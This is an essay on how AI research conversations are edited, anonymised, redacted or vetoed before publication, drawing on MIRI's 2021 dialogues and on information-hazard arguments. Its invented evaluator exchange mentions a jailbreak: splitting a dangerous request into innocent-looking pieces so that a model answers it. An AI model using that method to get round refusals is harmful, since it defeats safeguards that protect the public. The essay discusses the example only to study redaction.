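# Editing, redaction and veto in published AI research discussions

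## How a research conversation becomes a public record

AI researchers do much of their arguing in conversation, and many of these conversations later become public as chat logs, transcripts of podcasts or interviews, or notes of a phone call. Few reach the reader exactly as they happened. Somebody may first tidy the wording (editing), take out the names (anonymisation), cut a passage (redaction) or stop the whole thing from appearing (veto). The effects on the reader vary widely, from none when an editor deletes an "um" to missing the point of the conversation, which can happen when a company's lawyer deletes a paragraph.

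### What researchers publish, and for whom

A transcript is the written record of a conversation, either typed as chat or written down from speech. People usually publish a chat log because the argument is already typed and a proper paper would take months. Most readers are colleagues who want to follow a disagreement closely. A well-known example is the set of discussions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, began to release in 2021.

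Podcast transcripts have a wider audience because anyone can search and quote what a guest said. The *Transcripts* list on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes a discussion with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and many episodes of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast with safety researchers.

Interviewers more often want to show what a field thinks. Gates (2022) released 11 conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, mainly for people planning similar interviews. A later post on the same project, *AI Risk Discussions website*, presented a site for technical AI researchers.

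In a forum dialogue, a few invited people write to one another in a shared document and then publish the result. *Announcing Dialogues*, which introduced the format on the forum LessWrong, argues that people find it easier to explain a view to one particular person than to a general audience, and that readers get a kind of nuance they could otherwise get only by overhearing a conversation.

Notes of a conversation give the main points and leave out most of the words. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published *Sharing notes from conversations* after its staff had begun to learn a great deal from phone calls. They wanted donors and other funders to still see the reasons for their judgements. AI researchers publish similar summaries.

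Finally, AI companies publish written exchanges with outside evaluators, organisations such as METR that test the companies' models or review their safety claims. Companies do this to show that someone independent has examined the models or claims, and regulators, customers and other researchers read the exchanges to learn what the evaluators found.

### Four powers over a text

Two questions help to tell the interventions apart. Who holds the power? And can the reader see that somebody used it?

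**Light editing** means changing the spelling, wording, order or layout of a text without intending to change the speaker's claims. Whoever prepares the text normally has the power to do this. Readers can almost never see the individual changes, and at best find a note at the top that mentions them. If an editor alters a claim by accident, the change still counts as light editing, though done badly.

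**Anonymisation** means removing whatever identifies a speaker while keeping what the speaker said. An employer, a job title or a well-known anecdote can identify someone as surely as a name can. Interviewers usually do the anonymising, often because they promised to, and readers can usually tell from labels such as "Participant 4".

**Redaction** means removing content from a record that is still published. A redaction is marked if the reader can see where the cut is, and silent if not. A redaction of either kind is material if the missing content would affect the reader's judgement of the published conclusion. A speaker, an editor or a company may have the power to redact.

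Readers learn less from a general notice of redaction than from a mark where the text was cut. GiveWell's *Board Review Questions* for November 2021 open with a notice that the document contains redactions and that GiveWell does not indicate each of them, so readers know that something is missing but not where or how much. In the July 2022 edition, GiveWell marked one cut with the words "Details redacted" after a sentence about departing senior staff. Readers can therefore tell what the missing details concern and ask about them.

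**Veto** is one party's power to stop all or part of a record from appearing, whereas the other three are things done to a text. A veto can have an effect even if its holder never uses it, because an editor who needs someone's approval has a reason to soften the text before asking. Vetoing a single passage produces a page that looks just like a redacted one, and vetoing the whole record means that no page is published.

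### An invented exchange

This example is entirely invented. Joe Padgett, who works for an outside evaluator, is talking to Ines Falk, an engineer at the AI company Brightwater. Padgett asks, "Did the model refuse everything in the pathogen test?" Falk answers, "Yeah, I mean, it refused, it refused nearly all of it, and people at Brightwater were happy." Padgett says, "Nearly?" Falk replies, "Split the request into innocent-looking pieces and it answers every time, so I wouldn't call it safe."

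| Operation | What the reader sees | What the reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Light editing | Falk's first answer now runs: "It refused nearly all of it, and people at Brightwater were happy." The other lines do not change. | Nothing, unless a note mentions editing |
| Anonymisation | All four lines, with "an evaluator" and "an engineer" in place of the names and "the company" in place of "Brightwater" | That the names are missing |
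| Marked redaction | Falk's last line now runs: "*Method removed*, and it answers every time, so I wouldn't call it safe." | Where the cut is, and that a method exists |
| Silent redaction | Padgett's opening question and Falk's first answer, with nothing after them | Nothing |
| Veto over the whole exchange | No page | Nothing, unless somebody announces the refusal |

Of the published versions, the silent redaction does the most damage. Falk spoke every remaining word, but the redaction is material because it leads the reader to think that the model did well, when Falk would not call it safe. The marked version keeps her verdict and hides her reason, so the reader knows what she concluded but has to trust her judgment.

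Light editing can also introduce errors. An editor removing filler might cut "nearly" along with "I mean". Without "nearly", a partial result would sound complete, and Padgett's next question would no longer make sense.

A reader can sometimes tell from the published text that something was cut, but not who cut it or why. Falk might have reconsidered overnight and asked for the cut, Padgett might have thought the method too dangerous to print, or Brightwater might have refused to approve the text with the method in it. The published line would be the same in all three cases, so the reader has to be told which one happened.

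### From the invitation to the correction

Real conversations pass through more stages than this, and most leave less of a record. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) document their stages unusually well in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers, many from leading AI companies, about AI systems that could take over AI research.

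Before the first question, Field read out a script and asked each participant to say "I confirm". The script promised anonymity and allowed participants to skip any question. They could also change their answers or withdraw until the interviewers had anonymised the transcript, which was to happen within 48 hours. A silent exit is a withdrawal before publication that the public does not learn about, and a withdrawal during that period could easily have been one.

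The timing of such an agreement matters. At first, GiveWell's staff sometimes asked for permission to publish only after a call, and a few people objected that they had spoken frankly without knowing GiveWell might want to publish. One kind of complaint ended "now I feel ambushed". GiveWell then moved the request into the email that arranged the call. In its standard wording, it offered to keep anything confidential (redaction), make any changes the person wanted (editing), and drop the notes if asked (veto).

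Consent terms also limit what researchers can publish after an interview. The consent form for *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use public rankings of language models, bars the researchers from publishing the transcripts of their eight interviews, even with the names removed. They offer their interview guide and their scheme for classifying answers on request.

Speakers make the earliest cuts themselves by leaving things unsaid, and usually nobody can tell. *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 podcast interview with the OpenAI co-founder, contains an exception. Patel asked how engineers might get models to learn as people do. Sutskever said that he had many opinions on the matter, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" and that this was one of them. His answer told listeners that he was withholding something, although strictly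 speaking he redacted nothing, since the content never entered the record.

Field and colleagues recorded their calls, transcribed them with software, and promised to delete the recordings unless a participant asked otherwise. Deletion protects the speaker, but it also prevents anyone from later checking the transcript against the audio. GiveWell considered posting its recordings, but the idea made most people uncomfortable, so it asked to record for internal use only.

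**Editing.** The amount of editing varies more than the phrase "light editing" suggests. Gates thanks three people who helped clean up the transcripts. Patel, in a sponsor's notice above the Sutskever interview, wants his "reworded to read like essays", which goes well beyond removing the "ums". GiveWell gave up on full transcripts because the speakers had to read and edit so much, and its note-taker learned to write short notes that people would approve with few changes. I suspect this was mostly efficient, but it also lets a veto shape a text even when nobody uses it.

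**Names.** Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms and employers with broad types such as "Frontier AI Company". Even careful anonymisation can be uneven. Their main list of participants gives one doctoral student's affiliation only as "Academia", but an appendix names the university, perhaps with the student's permission. Participants can also give up anonymity later, as Michael Littman and David Duvenaud did when they allowed the transcripts of their interviews with Gates to appear under their names.

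Field and colleagues drew on between 17 and 25 hours of talk for a paper with quotations and counts. This cutting is selection rather than redaction, because the transcripts never appeared and readers of such a paper don't expect them. The script provided for deleting even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete.

**Approval.** Participants in that study could review their quotations before publication. In a full publication review, a party reads the text before release and may demand changes or refuse approval. Published records occasionally show that approval is still pending. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* ends its list with a note that the interviewers are still waiting for permission to publish more summaries, so readers know the list is incomplete.

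Forum dialogues divide the power differently. Under the rules in *Announcing Dialogues*, a change to a partner's words becomes a suggestion that the partner can accept or reject. The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people who try to do good with evidence, later adopted the same software. According to *Introducing Dialogues + Donation Debate Week*, any participant there could publish a finished dialogue, so the software lets writers block changes to their own words but doesn't let anyone veto publication.

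There can also be a delay between an interview and its write-up. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of 17 interviews, the delay was mostly one to four months, and a year in one case. By then, the speaker may no longer hold an opinion that the record accurately reports.

Editors can correct an online record after its release, and a public revision log lets readers see what changed. For example, an editor of the EA Forum's reference entry *Information hazard* replaced its definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, explaining in the log that the old one did not specify that the information was true.

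### Hazard, reputation and open debate

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information and doesn't require that any harm has already happened.

A few of the many types Bostrom distinguishes matter for published conversations. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something potent that is already public. In the invented exchange, Falk's trick of splitting up a request would be an idea hazard, and a list of the exact requests that worked would be a data hazard. If the trick had already appeared in print, repeating it could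 still create an attention hazard.

Two further types concern the speaker's own interests. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's know-how. Firms protect themselves partly with non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which someone promises not to reveal specified information to outsiders. A signaling hazard arises from what a statement reveals about the speaker, as when serious academics avoid a topic because it also attracts crackpots.

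Bostrom does not try to establish how common or serious the harms from information are, or how they compare with its benefits. Calling a passage an information hazard therefore gives a reason to cut it, but whoever decides still has to weigh that reason against others. Besides the hazard of what people might do with the passage, there is the speaker's reputation, or their employer's, and the loss to open debate if critics cannot correct the passage or build on it. Nonlinear, a group that helps start new projects, includes lost research progress and barriers to new talent in its summary of the costs of secrecy.

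## Editing the wording and removing names

Editors may change a conversation to fix typos and clumsy speech, not only to remove hazards or secrets. Participants may also want their names removed so that they can say what they think. Both reasons are ordinary, but readers use the exact words and the names as evidence, so even a well-meant change can take some of that evidence away.

In late 2021, MIRI published a long debate between named people, along with a list of the editors' changes. It also published a discussion in which Yudkowsky answers questions from a group who nearly all appear as "Anonymous", with the editing described in five words.

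### An itemised editing note

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in writing about how hard it will be to align advanced AI, that is, to get it to pursue what people want. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was the more optimistic of the two. They typed in private channels that MIRI had set up on Discord, a chat service, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. The published series starts with a note from the editors, who describe the logs as a complete record of those channels and list their changes:

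- They fixed typos and "a handful of confusingly-worded sentences".
- They added paragraph breaks, and also figures and links that the speakers had mentioned.
- They swapped the order of some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, and used extra timestamps to show where.
- They sometimes combined logs when the conversation had moved from one channel to another.
- They took out the names of people who preferred not to be cited, and redacted nothing else of substance.

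They also added summaries that Ngo and Soares kept in Google Docs during the debate, along with other people's replies. Colours separate the two main speakers' chat from everyone else's, and from the Google Docs text and inline comments.

This is a good editing note because readers learn what kinds of change to expect and can even locate the reordered messages. But the log doesn't show which sentences the editors reworded, and rewording is the listed change that could most easily alter a claim by accident. The rewordings may all be harmless. Yudkowsky reread the dialogue before it appeared, since he comments on how it reads, so at least one speaker had a chance to object.

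The editors say they redacted nothing substantive except the names they removed. They seem right to count the names as substantive, because a debater's report that an expert agrees with him is much more useful when readers know which expert.

The extra timestamps help readers work out the order in which messages were sent. In a block of text marked 11:27 and 11:33, Yudkowsky argues that abilities which look separate often depend on the same underlying machinery. For example, a system that can drive red cars can almost certainly drive blue ones. Below it, Ngo asks whether Yudkowsky's view rules out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo's question is marked 11:32, so he asked it before the last part of the argument arrived, although on the page he seems to read the whole argument and then change the subject.

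The same thing happens in both directions in the next two blocks. Yudkowsky's answer has the times 11:34 and 11:39, and Ngo's response has 11:36 and 11:40. The two men were typing at the same time, and the editors grouped each man's messages together. This is much easier to read than the original order would have been, but the times are at the top of each block and don't show where one message ends and the next begins. A reader can therefore tell that the messages crossed, but not always which sentence answers which.

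### Second thoughts with a date on them

The series opens with two comments that Yudkowsky wrote on 6 November, two months after the conversation that follows them. The editors label both as follow-ups.

In one comment, he describes a fault he noticed on rereading. He had arrived with guesses about where the real disagreement lay, and he pursued them while Ngo was asking his own questions, so his early messages look as if he were refusing to answer. He adds that he thinks he often does answer later, though perhaps not in the same part of the series.

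The comment serves readers better than if Yudkowsky had asked the editors to rewrite the messages, because readers can see both how he argued in September and what he thought of it in November.

The other comment is about summaries. He expected many people to know the dialogue only through someone's summary, and some early attempts had gone wrong. His requests further down in the text hadn't worked, so he asks readers at the very top to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He also asks them not to present a hypothetical he only sketched in a September 2021 conversation as his main scenario.

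His reason is that he says different things to different people, depending on where each gets stuck, so what he stressed to Ngo is a poor guide to what he considers most important. A reader who writes "replied that" is reporting what they observed, but one who writes "main" is inferring what he thinks, and in his experience that inference is often wrong.

This seems a fair request from someone whose views people quote a lot, and a summariser can easily respect it when reporting a single reply. It is harder to respect when criticising the whole case, because a critic has to decide which arguments the case depends on, and a summary made entirely of "he replied that" makes a passing remark look as important as a central premise. Critics can still make that judgement if they present it as their own.

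The last log in the series, Shah and Yudkowsky, begins with summaries of the earlier debate, including one by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. The introduction similarly labels Shah's summary, mentioning that he has since revised it and published the new version in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Readers who notice differences between the two versions therefore know which is later. In this log, the colours also separate emails and follow-ups from the chat.

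### Editing as correction

An edited transcript of speech can be more faithful than an unedited one. In 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. LessWrong users quickly posted transcripts of the interview and a follow-up question session so that people on the site could discuss it while it was fresh. An editor later produced corrected versions of both and listed some of the errors most likely to have misled readers.

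The first transcript mistakenly attributed one of Yudkowsky's lines to a host. The host was asking why an AI would automatically hate us, and Yudkowsky interrupted to reject the premise, saying "It doesn't hate you." The transcript put those words in the middle of the host's question, so the host seemed to contradict himself.

Another transcription error obscured whom Yudkowsky trusted. He was wondering where he might work next and named the AI companies Conjecture and Anthropic, as well as Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation. The first transcript ran the names together and continued "being the only ones I really trust at this point", so readers could easily have thought he trusted all three. The corrected version repeats "Redwood Research" before "being", which shows that he meant only Redwood.

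The smallest error was a single word. Yudkowsky said that the economist Robin Hanson, an old opponent in debates about AI, saw the outcome of their argument differently, "and would probably be happy to expound on that at length". The first transcript had "I" in place of "and", so Yudkowsky appeared to be offering to do so himself.

Each of these tiny corrections changes a claim in the written text. They can still count as light editing, because an editor must preserve the claim the speaker made, and transcription errors may already have changed it.

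One disputed correction concerned Yudkowsky's remark that people in "crypto" are good at breaking things, and that some of them might usefully try to break AI systems. The editor printed "crypto[graphy]". A commenter who checked the recording thought Yudkowsky meant cryptocurrency, which suited the podcast and one of the hosts' earlier questions. When asked whether Yudkowsky had confirmed the other meaning, the editor pointed instead to his tone of voice in the video, his use of "cryptographical systems" a few sentences later, and his habit of comparing AI safety with cryptography. The commenter found this reasonable, but still thought the insertion was bold for someone who claimed to be correcting errors.

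The editor is probably right about what Yudkowsky meant, but the commenter is right that adding the letters was interpretation, not transcription. The editor had put the added letters in square brackets, so the commenter could see and dispute them. Readers of the Ngo debate could have done the same if MIRI's editors had bracketed the handful of sentences they reworded.

The editor also left out the first 15 minutes of the question session, which were mostly advertisements and announcements, and said so. This is technically a redaction, but hardly a material one, since Yudkowsky wasn't there yet. The first transcript of that session was so poor that the editor thought it might leave careless readers with less accurate beliefs than before. The editor asked for the corrections to be added to the original interview post too. Its authors missed the message at first, but later updated their text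 and apologized.

### A suggestion the partner can reject

The Bankless editor could settle most questions by playing the recording. A typed dialogue has no recording, but an editor can usually ask its authors. LessWrong built this step into its software, which turns a participant's change to a partner's words into a suggestion.

*Announcing Dialogues* gives "I've got dinner soon" as an example of a remark people might cut at the end. Participants can delete such a line if they wrote it, but need their partner's consent if the partner did. An editor who has misunderstood a claim will usually find out, because the person who made it has to approve the new version.

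The announcement describes no such check on changes to one's own words, and the text stays editable. A participant could therefore strengthen an argument after the partner has answered the weaker version, without changing the partner's words.

Participants in a dialogue can watch each other type. *Announcing Dialogues* says it's fine to draft a reply to an unfinished message, as long as the other person gets to post first. Someone could easily reply to a sentence that its author then deletes before posting, and the published dialogue would contain the reply but not the sentence.

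### When light editing changes the argument

An editor who checks that each sentence keeps its meaning may still misrepresent a conversation, because changing or moving one person's words can alter what someone else appears to say. The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky is a good test case, although its editors made none of the mistakes imagined below.

Reordering a log can misrepresent a speaker even when every word is genuine. Between 11:50 and 11:51, Yudkowsky answers three points about how humans differ from neural networks with "I agree", "This seems indisputable" and "I continue to nod". In his next message, at 11:52, Ngo suggests that we could build AIs that help to solve the alignment problem before we build any that would decide to take over the world. If "I continue to nod" were moved to just after this message, Yudkowsky would seem to concede one of the main points in dispute, but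 he rejects the suggestion a few minutes later.

If two people each sent a long message before reading the other's, swapping the messages does little harm. But a short answer means nothing without the message above it, so an editor who moves one changes what the writer claimed. An extra timestamp would help a careful reader notice the change, but most people don't read timestamps.

At 12:04, Yudkowsky considers an AI about as clever as a "village idiot" and trained only on subjects like mathematics. He writes that using some of its output will "proooobably not destroy the world". The editors kept the stretched spelling, which serves as a hedge. Correcting it to "probably" would have made him sound noticeably less worried about the end of the world.

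Transcribers face the same choice. The corrected Bankless transcript omits many stammers and false starts, but its editor restored the "kind of" in "I kind of feel like", which the first version had dropped. This was good judgement, because much of the disagreement among these researchers is about how confident to be, so a phrase that expresses doubt is usually part of the claim.

Ngo first asked what types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky began, at 11:04, by explaining that he usually argues by looking for a step in the other person's plan that is harder than that person realises. Ngo replied at 11:07 that he didn't have a particular plan in mind. Yudkowsky didn't answer the question directly until 11:09.

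This is the kind of exchange that Yudkowsky regretted in November. Suppose he had fixed it by moving the direct answer up to 11:04 and deleting the remark about plans. Everything left under his name would still be something he wrote and believed. But Ngo would now respond to a clear answer by denying he had a plan, though nobody had mentioned one, and the fault would appear to be Ngo's instead of Yudkowsky's.

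An improvement made after the other person has replied should not count as light editing, however small it is. A dated follow-up comment can add the improvement without changing the text that person answered. Two people may also agree to rework both sides of an exchange, and the result may well be better written, but they should then tell readers that it is a joint essay in the form of a conversation.

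### A room without names

In the other MIRI publication, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky takes questions from invitees in early September 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky's opening message sets out the terms of the discussion.

He said anonymity was partly meant to help him learn what this group really thought, so he asked people to post only their own thoughts, not things that somebody else might think. His own messages would carry his name, but everyone else would be anonymous, "not pseudonymous", and neither he nor MIRI would know which invitee had sent what. He asked people not to pass on the link to the room. He intended to let MIRI save and publish parts of the conversation at its own discretion, without any mention of who the anonymous speakers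 could have been.

A pseudonym, such as "Participant 4" in an interview study, hides who a speaker is but puts the same label on all of that speaker's messages. The speakers in this chat are anonymous and all share one label, so readers can't tell whether two messages came from the same person or how many people spoke.

Yudkowsky thanks Ben Weinstein-Raun for building chathamroom.com, the site that hosted the chat. The name presumably alludes to the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else attended.

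The terms of the chat differ from the rule in two ways. At a Chatham House meeting the people in the room can see who is talking, so they can weigh a remark by its source even though outsiders can't. In Yudkowsky's chat nobody could. The rule also leaves every participant free to report what was said, while Yudkowsky reserved publication for MIRI. (He asked people not to share the link, and didn't say whether they could repeat what they had read.)

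Anonymous participants were hidden even from the host, so if MIRI wanted to reword an unclear anonymous message, it didn't know whom to ask. The sort of check that LessWrong later built into dialogues only works if the editor can find the author, and here the author would have had to come forward.

### What did "partially redacted" cover?

The post is presented, without further explanation, as "a partially redacted and lightly edited transcript", and MIRI's own copy of Yudkowsky's chat opens with the same words. The chat has no marks where passages are missing and no note about what sort of thing MIRI took out. Readers left about thirty comments on the EA Forum, where the chat also appeared, but none of them asked what was missing.

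"Redacted" can't simply refer to the speakers' names, because the speakers were anonymous from the start. MIRI may have cut identifying details, the name of a third party, a tedious stretch, or an idea that somebody thought unwise to spread. Each would be a different kind of decision, and readers can't tell which MIRI made. The cuts count as silent redactions because nobody can see where they are, although the opening sentence mentions that they exist.

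The Ngo debate's editors avoided this problem by adding one sentence saying that they had removed some names and nothing else of substance. A similar sentence here, such as "we removed two passages that might identify a speaker", would not have revealed anyone's identity.

The messages also have no timestamps, which makes it hard to tell when at least one of them was written. Partway through, Yudkowsky writes "Context that is potentially missing here and should be included", then explains why AI companies should let researchers leave results unpublished. He may have typed this during the conversation or added it afterwards for outside readers. In the Ngo series, a later addition would have carried a date.

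Other additions are easy to recognise. A quotation from Soares about how soon AGI might arrive appears before the chat, because the participants had said little on that subject. Yudkowsky also softens the chat's message, without changing the chat, in a preface about his own gloom. The researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that pessimism about cooperation between AI companies can be self-fulfilling, so he adds that he thinks some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world.

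### What a name is worth

It is unclear whether anonymity made people more candid. Yudkowsky's anonymous invitees do contradict him. One tells him that he underestimates the value of solving small problems, and another finds one of his scenarios possible but not very plausible. But Ngo contradicted him just as steadily under his own name, and the harshest remarks in the chat come from Yudkowsky, the host, who also used his own name. He says that Paul Christiano's foundational ideas are "all wrong", and that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, will achieve too little too late.

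Yudkowsky could be rude with less risk than a young researcher who hopes to be hired by one of the organisations under discussion.

The argument that followed on LessWrong gives some evidence of this pressure. One commenter attacked MIRI and Yudkowsky at length for dismissing other people's work. He wrote that criticising them too hard was taboo, and that he could break the taboo only because he was annoyed enough. A couple of people told him privately that they were annoyed too, but evidently preferred not to say so in public. He later apologised for his tone, and another commenter worried that the apology was itself a kind of submission.

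The same episode shows why names are useful. Because people knew whom they were answering, they could press the commenter for a positive case, correct his mistakes about Yudkowsky's position, and persuade him that he had been unfair. Ngo convinced him to apologise. Nobody can do that with an anonymous speaker after the discussion has ended. By contrast, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), the discussion that concluded the series of named debates, invited readers to put questions to the participants. Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah had all said they were interested in answering.

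Anonymity probably makes people somewhat more candid, though a single chat isn't enough to tell how much. Its drawbacks are easier to find, because there are examples throughout the chat.

The first drawback of removing names is that readers can't judge a speaker's expertise. For example, an anonymous participant remarks that DeepMind and OpenAI probably don't publish everything they do. Readers can't tell whether this is useful testimony from an employee of either company or a guess from a student.

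Removing names also hides people's interests. In one chat, someone asks what "RR" is, and someone else explains that it is Redwood Research, then only a couple of months old. The person answering names the people who run it, praises the idea behind it and says that a website should be ready in a few days. Readers can't be sure whether this is a well-informed friend or a member of staff describing their own employer. The writer says "they" rather than "we", which suggests an outsider but proves little, because people in the chat were trying not to be recognised.

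The most serious loss may be consistency, because readers can't tell whether two anonymous remarks came from the same person. One anonymous participant proposes using AI only on well-specified problems, as a way to buy time. Much later, an anonymous participant tells another speaker that his intuitions sound like the "well-specified problems" idea. If these are two people, the idea had made an impression on a second researcher, but if they are the same person, he was promoting his own proposal. Readers therefore can't judge how much support the idea had.

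Even the participants had trouble telling who was being addressed. Yudkowsky directs a rather sharp remark at anyone who still doubts the power of nanotechnology after reading the standard book. An anonymous participant replies that he isn't sure whether "you" means him, and that he was only curious.

One invitee, Steve Omohundro, believes that mathematical proof can keep AI systems safe. He set out fourteen numbered points and gave up his anonymity, telling Yudkowsky that he was happy for his name to appear in any discussion of them. The chat is much easier to judge from then on, because readers can follow his position through four messages and several objections. They can also see him admit that he still doesn't know how to constrain an AI's use of language, and look up the earlier work he links to.

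An editor could easily undo this by cutting part of what Omohundro said. A reader who later reviewed the post, and ranked it second among all the MIRI dialogues, found Omohundro's part about different computing paradigms less valuable and guessed that edited versions should leave it out. Cutting it might well make the article livelier, but it would remove much of the case made by the only participant who disagreed with Yudkowsky under his own name, so nobody should present the cut as light editing.

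Editors can compromise between printing a full name and removing it. A stable pseudonym lets readers judge whether a person's remarks are consistent, and a broad description of the employer, such as Field and colleagues gave for their interviewees, gives them some idea of the person's expertise and interests. For most published discussions, these compromises seem better than calling everyone "Anonymous". The drawback is that a pseudonym links all of a person's remarks, so a reader who recognises the speaker in one remark can attribute the rest.

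Several anonymous messages in Yudkowsky's chat are entirely in lower case, and in a small field, colleagues may recognise who types that way. To protect those speakers properly, an editor would have to add capital letters. This would be a light edit, but it would remove one of the few clues readers have to which messages came from the same person.

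## Redacting ideas judged dangerous

Removing an idea judged dangerous, unlike removing a name, takes away part of the speaker's argument, so readers can't assess it. Such a cut needs a good reason, and the usual one is that the passage is an information hazard. Anthropic, for example, gives misuse as one ground for its redactions.

Spelled out, the argument for cutting a passage has five premises:

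1. The passage contains an idea that somebody could use.
2. Somebody who would misuse the idea, or use it to speed up dangerous work, will read it.
3. That reader would not soon have the idea anyway.
4. The harm would exceed the passage's value to safety research.
5. Cutting the passage would keep the idea from that reader.

An editor can easily check whether an idea looks dangerous and forget the other four premises for redacting it. An editor who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five hold. Even so, a one-in-three chance of preventing a disaster may be well worth losing a paragraph.

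A published idea could help a criminal attack someone, or help a well-meaning engineer at an AI company make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. People who discuss redaction on LessWrong tend to worry about the engineer, while academic work on publication focuses more on the criminal.

### How much does a conversation give away?

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky lists five stages at which a researcher can stop: keeping a result quiet, announcing and demonstrating it, publishing a paper explaining how to get it, releasing the code, and releasing the trained model. He claims that each further stage uses up more of the time left before AGI arrives.

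He regards this time as a common resource that researchers have an incentive to waste, because each stage also brings them more prestige. He thinks it is futile to hope that everyone will act against their own interests, so he wants companies to pay and promote people who keep discoveries to themselves.

He also thinks secrecy has to start early. If a company waits until its system is obviously about to become AGI, nearly everything a competitor needs will already be public, and the next group might need only three more months. He wants companies to share ideas only with employees who need to know them, because if 150 employees know an idea, he expects some of them to chat about it over a beer with outsiders present.

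The order of the stages seems right, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much time is lost at each one. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, offers a little evidence. It reports that OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 probably helped similar models to spread, partly by revealing technical insights and partly through publicity. If publicity matters, a group gives something away as soon as it announces a result.

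Transcripts rarely contain code or a trained model, so they usually belong near the start of Yudkowsky's list. This suggests an objection to the first premise, which is that the passage contains a usable idea. Most ideas about AI don't work, so the valuable knowledge is which ones do, and a reader can't easily tell. In a 2024 argument on LessWrong, one commenter said that people learn to ignore ideas that come without experiments or the support of a respected researcher.

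If the commenter is right, editors should worry more about speakers confirming that an idea works than about speakers proposing one. A suggestion like "Maybe someone could try this" is one of many guesses. But a speaker who says "We tried it last year and it worked" reveals a result that wasn't public, even without giving details. A famous name can have a similar effect, so an editor could sometimes make a speculative passage safer by removing the name and keeping the idea.

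One objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will matter. A participant in the same argument gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers had hoped it would help with alignment, but the participant said it had also let OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a generally useful product. Another participant was sceptical of the example, so even with hindsight, people who know the field disagree about whether a famous piece of safety work sped up AI.

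### Would the wrong reader need it?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it than to people who want to prevent misuse. They argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it themselves.

Which people a release helps most depends on what the researchers release. An original insight helps very capable people who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable people, because experts could write their own after reading the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. So a conversation that contains ideas but no code is mainly dangerous in the hands of experts.

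Most criminals probably won't read a specialist website's transcript of researchers arguing for hours, but the engineers who worry Yudkowsky work in the same small field as those researchers and can easily follow the same websites.

AI models can also learn from the text. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an EA Forum post, warns that companies train AI on public posts. Someone who describes a new way for an AI to cause harm may be describing it to a future AI. The post considers moving such discussions to private channels, but points out that independent researchers would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously.

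AI has probably shifted the Goldilocks zone towards less skilled people since 2020, though it is hard to say whether the zone has grown. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automation makes the problem of dual-use research, which can serve good or harmful ends, "fundamentally asymmetric", and that science may have to give up unconditional openness. One plausible reason is that people with AI assistants need less skill to carry out a published method. But an assistant might also help them discover the method themselves, in which case publication would matter less.

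Researchers often defend publication by saying someone else will publish the idea soon. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding back the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing an idea does less harm if attackers would discover it themselves or get it from one another. But they think researchers should ignore the chance that other researchers will publish it, because each could use the others as an excuse. They want researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make.

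This principle is good for setting a norm but less convincing for a single transcript. If another group's paper with the same idea is due next week, cutting the idea today protects almost nobody. Usually, though, an editor doesn't know of any such paper, so "everyone will know this soon" is only a guess, and people who want to publish have a motive to believe it.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

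Publishing a dangerous idea can make people safer if it helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this often happens in computer security. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and users' computers often install it automatically. Attackers may well have found the flaw even if no one had published it.

Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

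Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits ordinary social life. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Such fraud relies on people recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

Detecting AI-generated material helps only up to a point. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples.

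Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They consider only the effects on security, not the wider benefits of open science, so an editor who accepts their conclusion still has to weigh those benefits before making a cut.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the overall balance between attackers and defenders as an open question. It mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI developed for defence may also help attackers.

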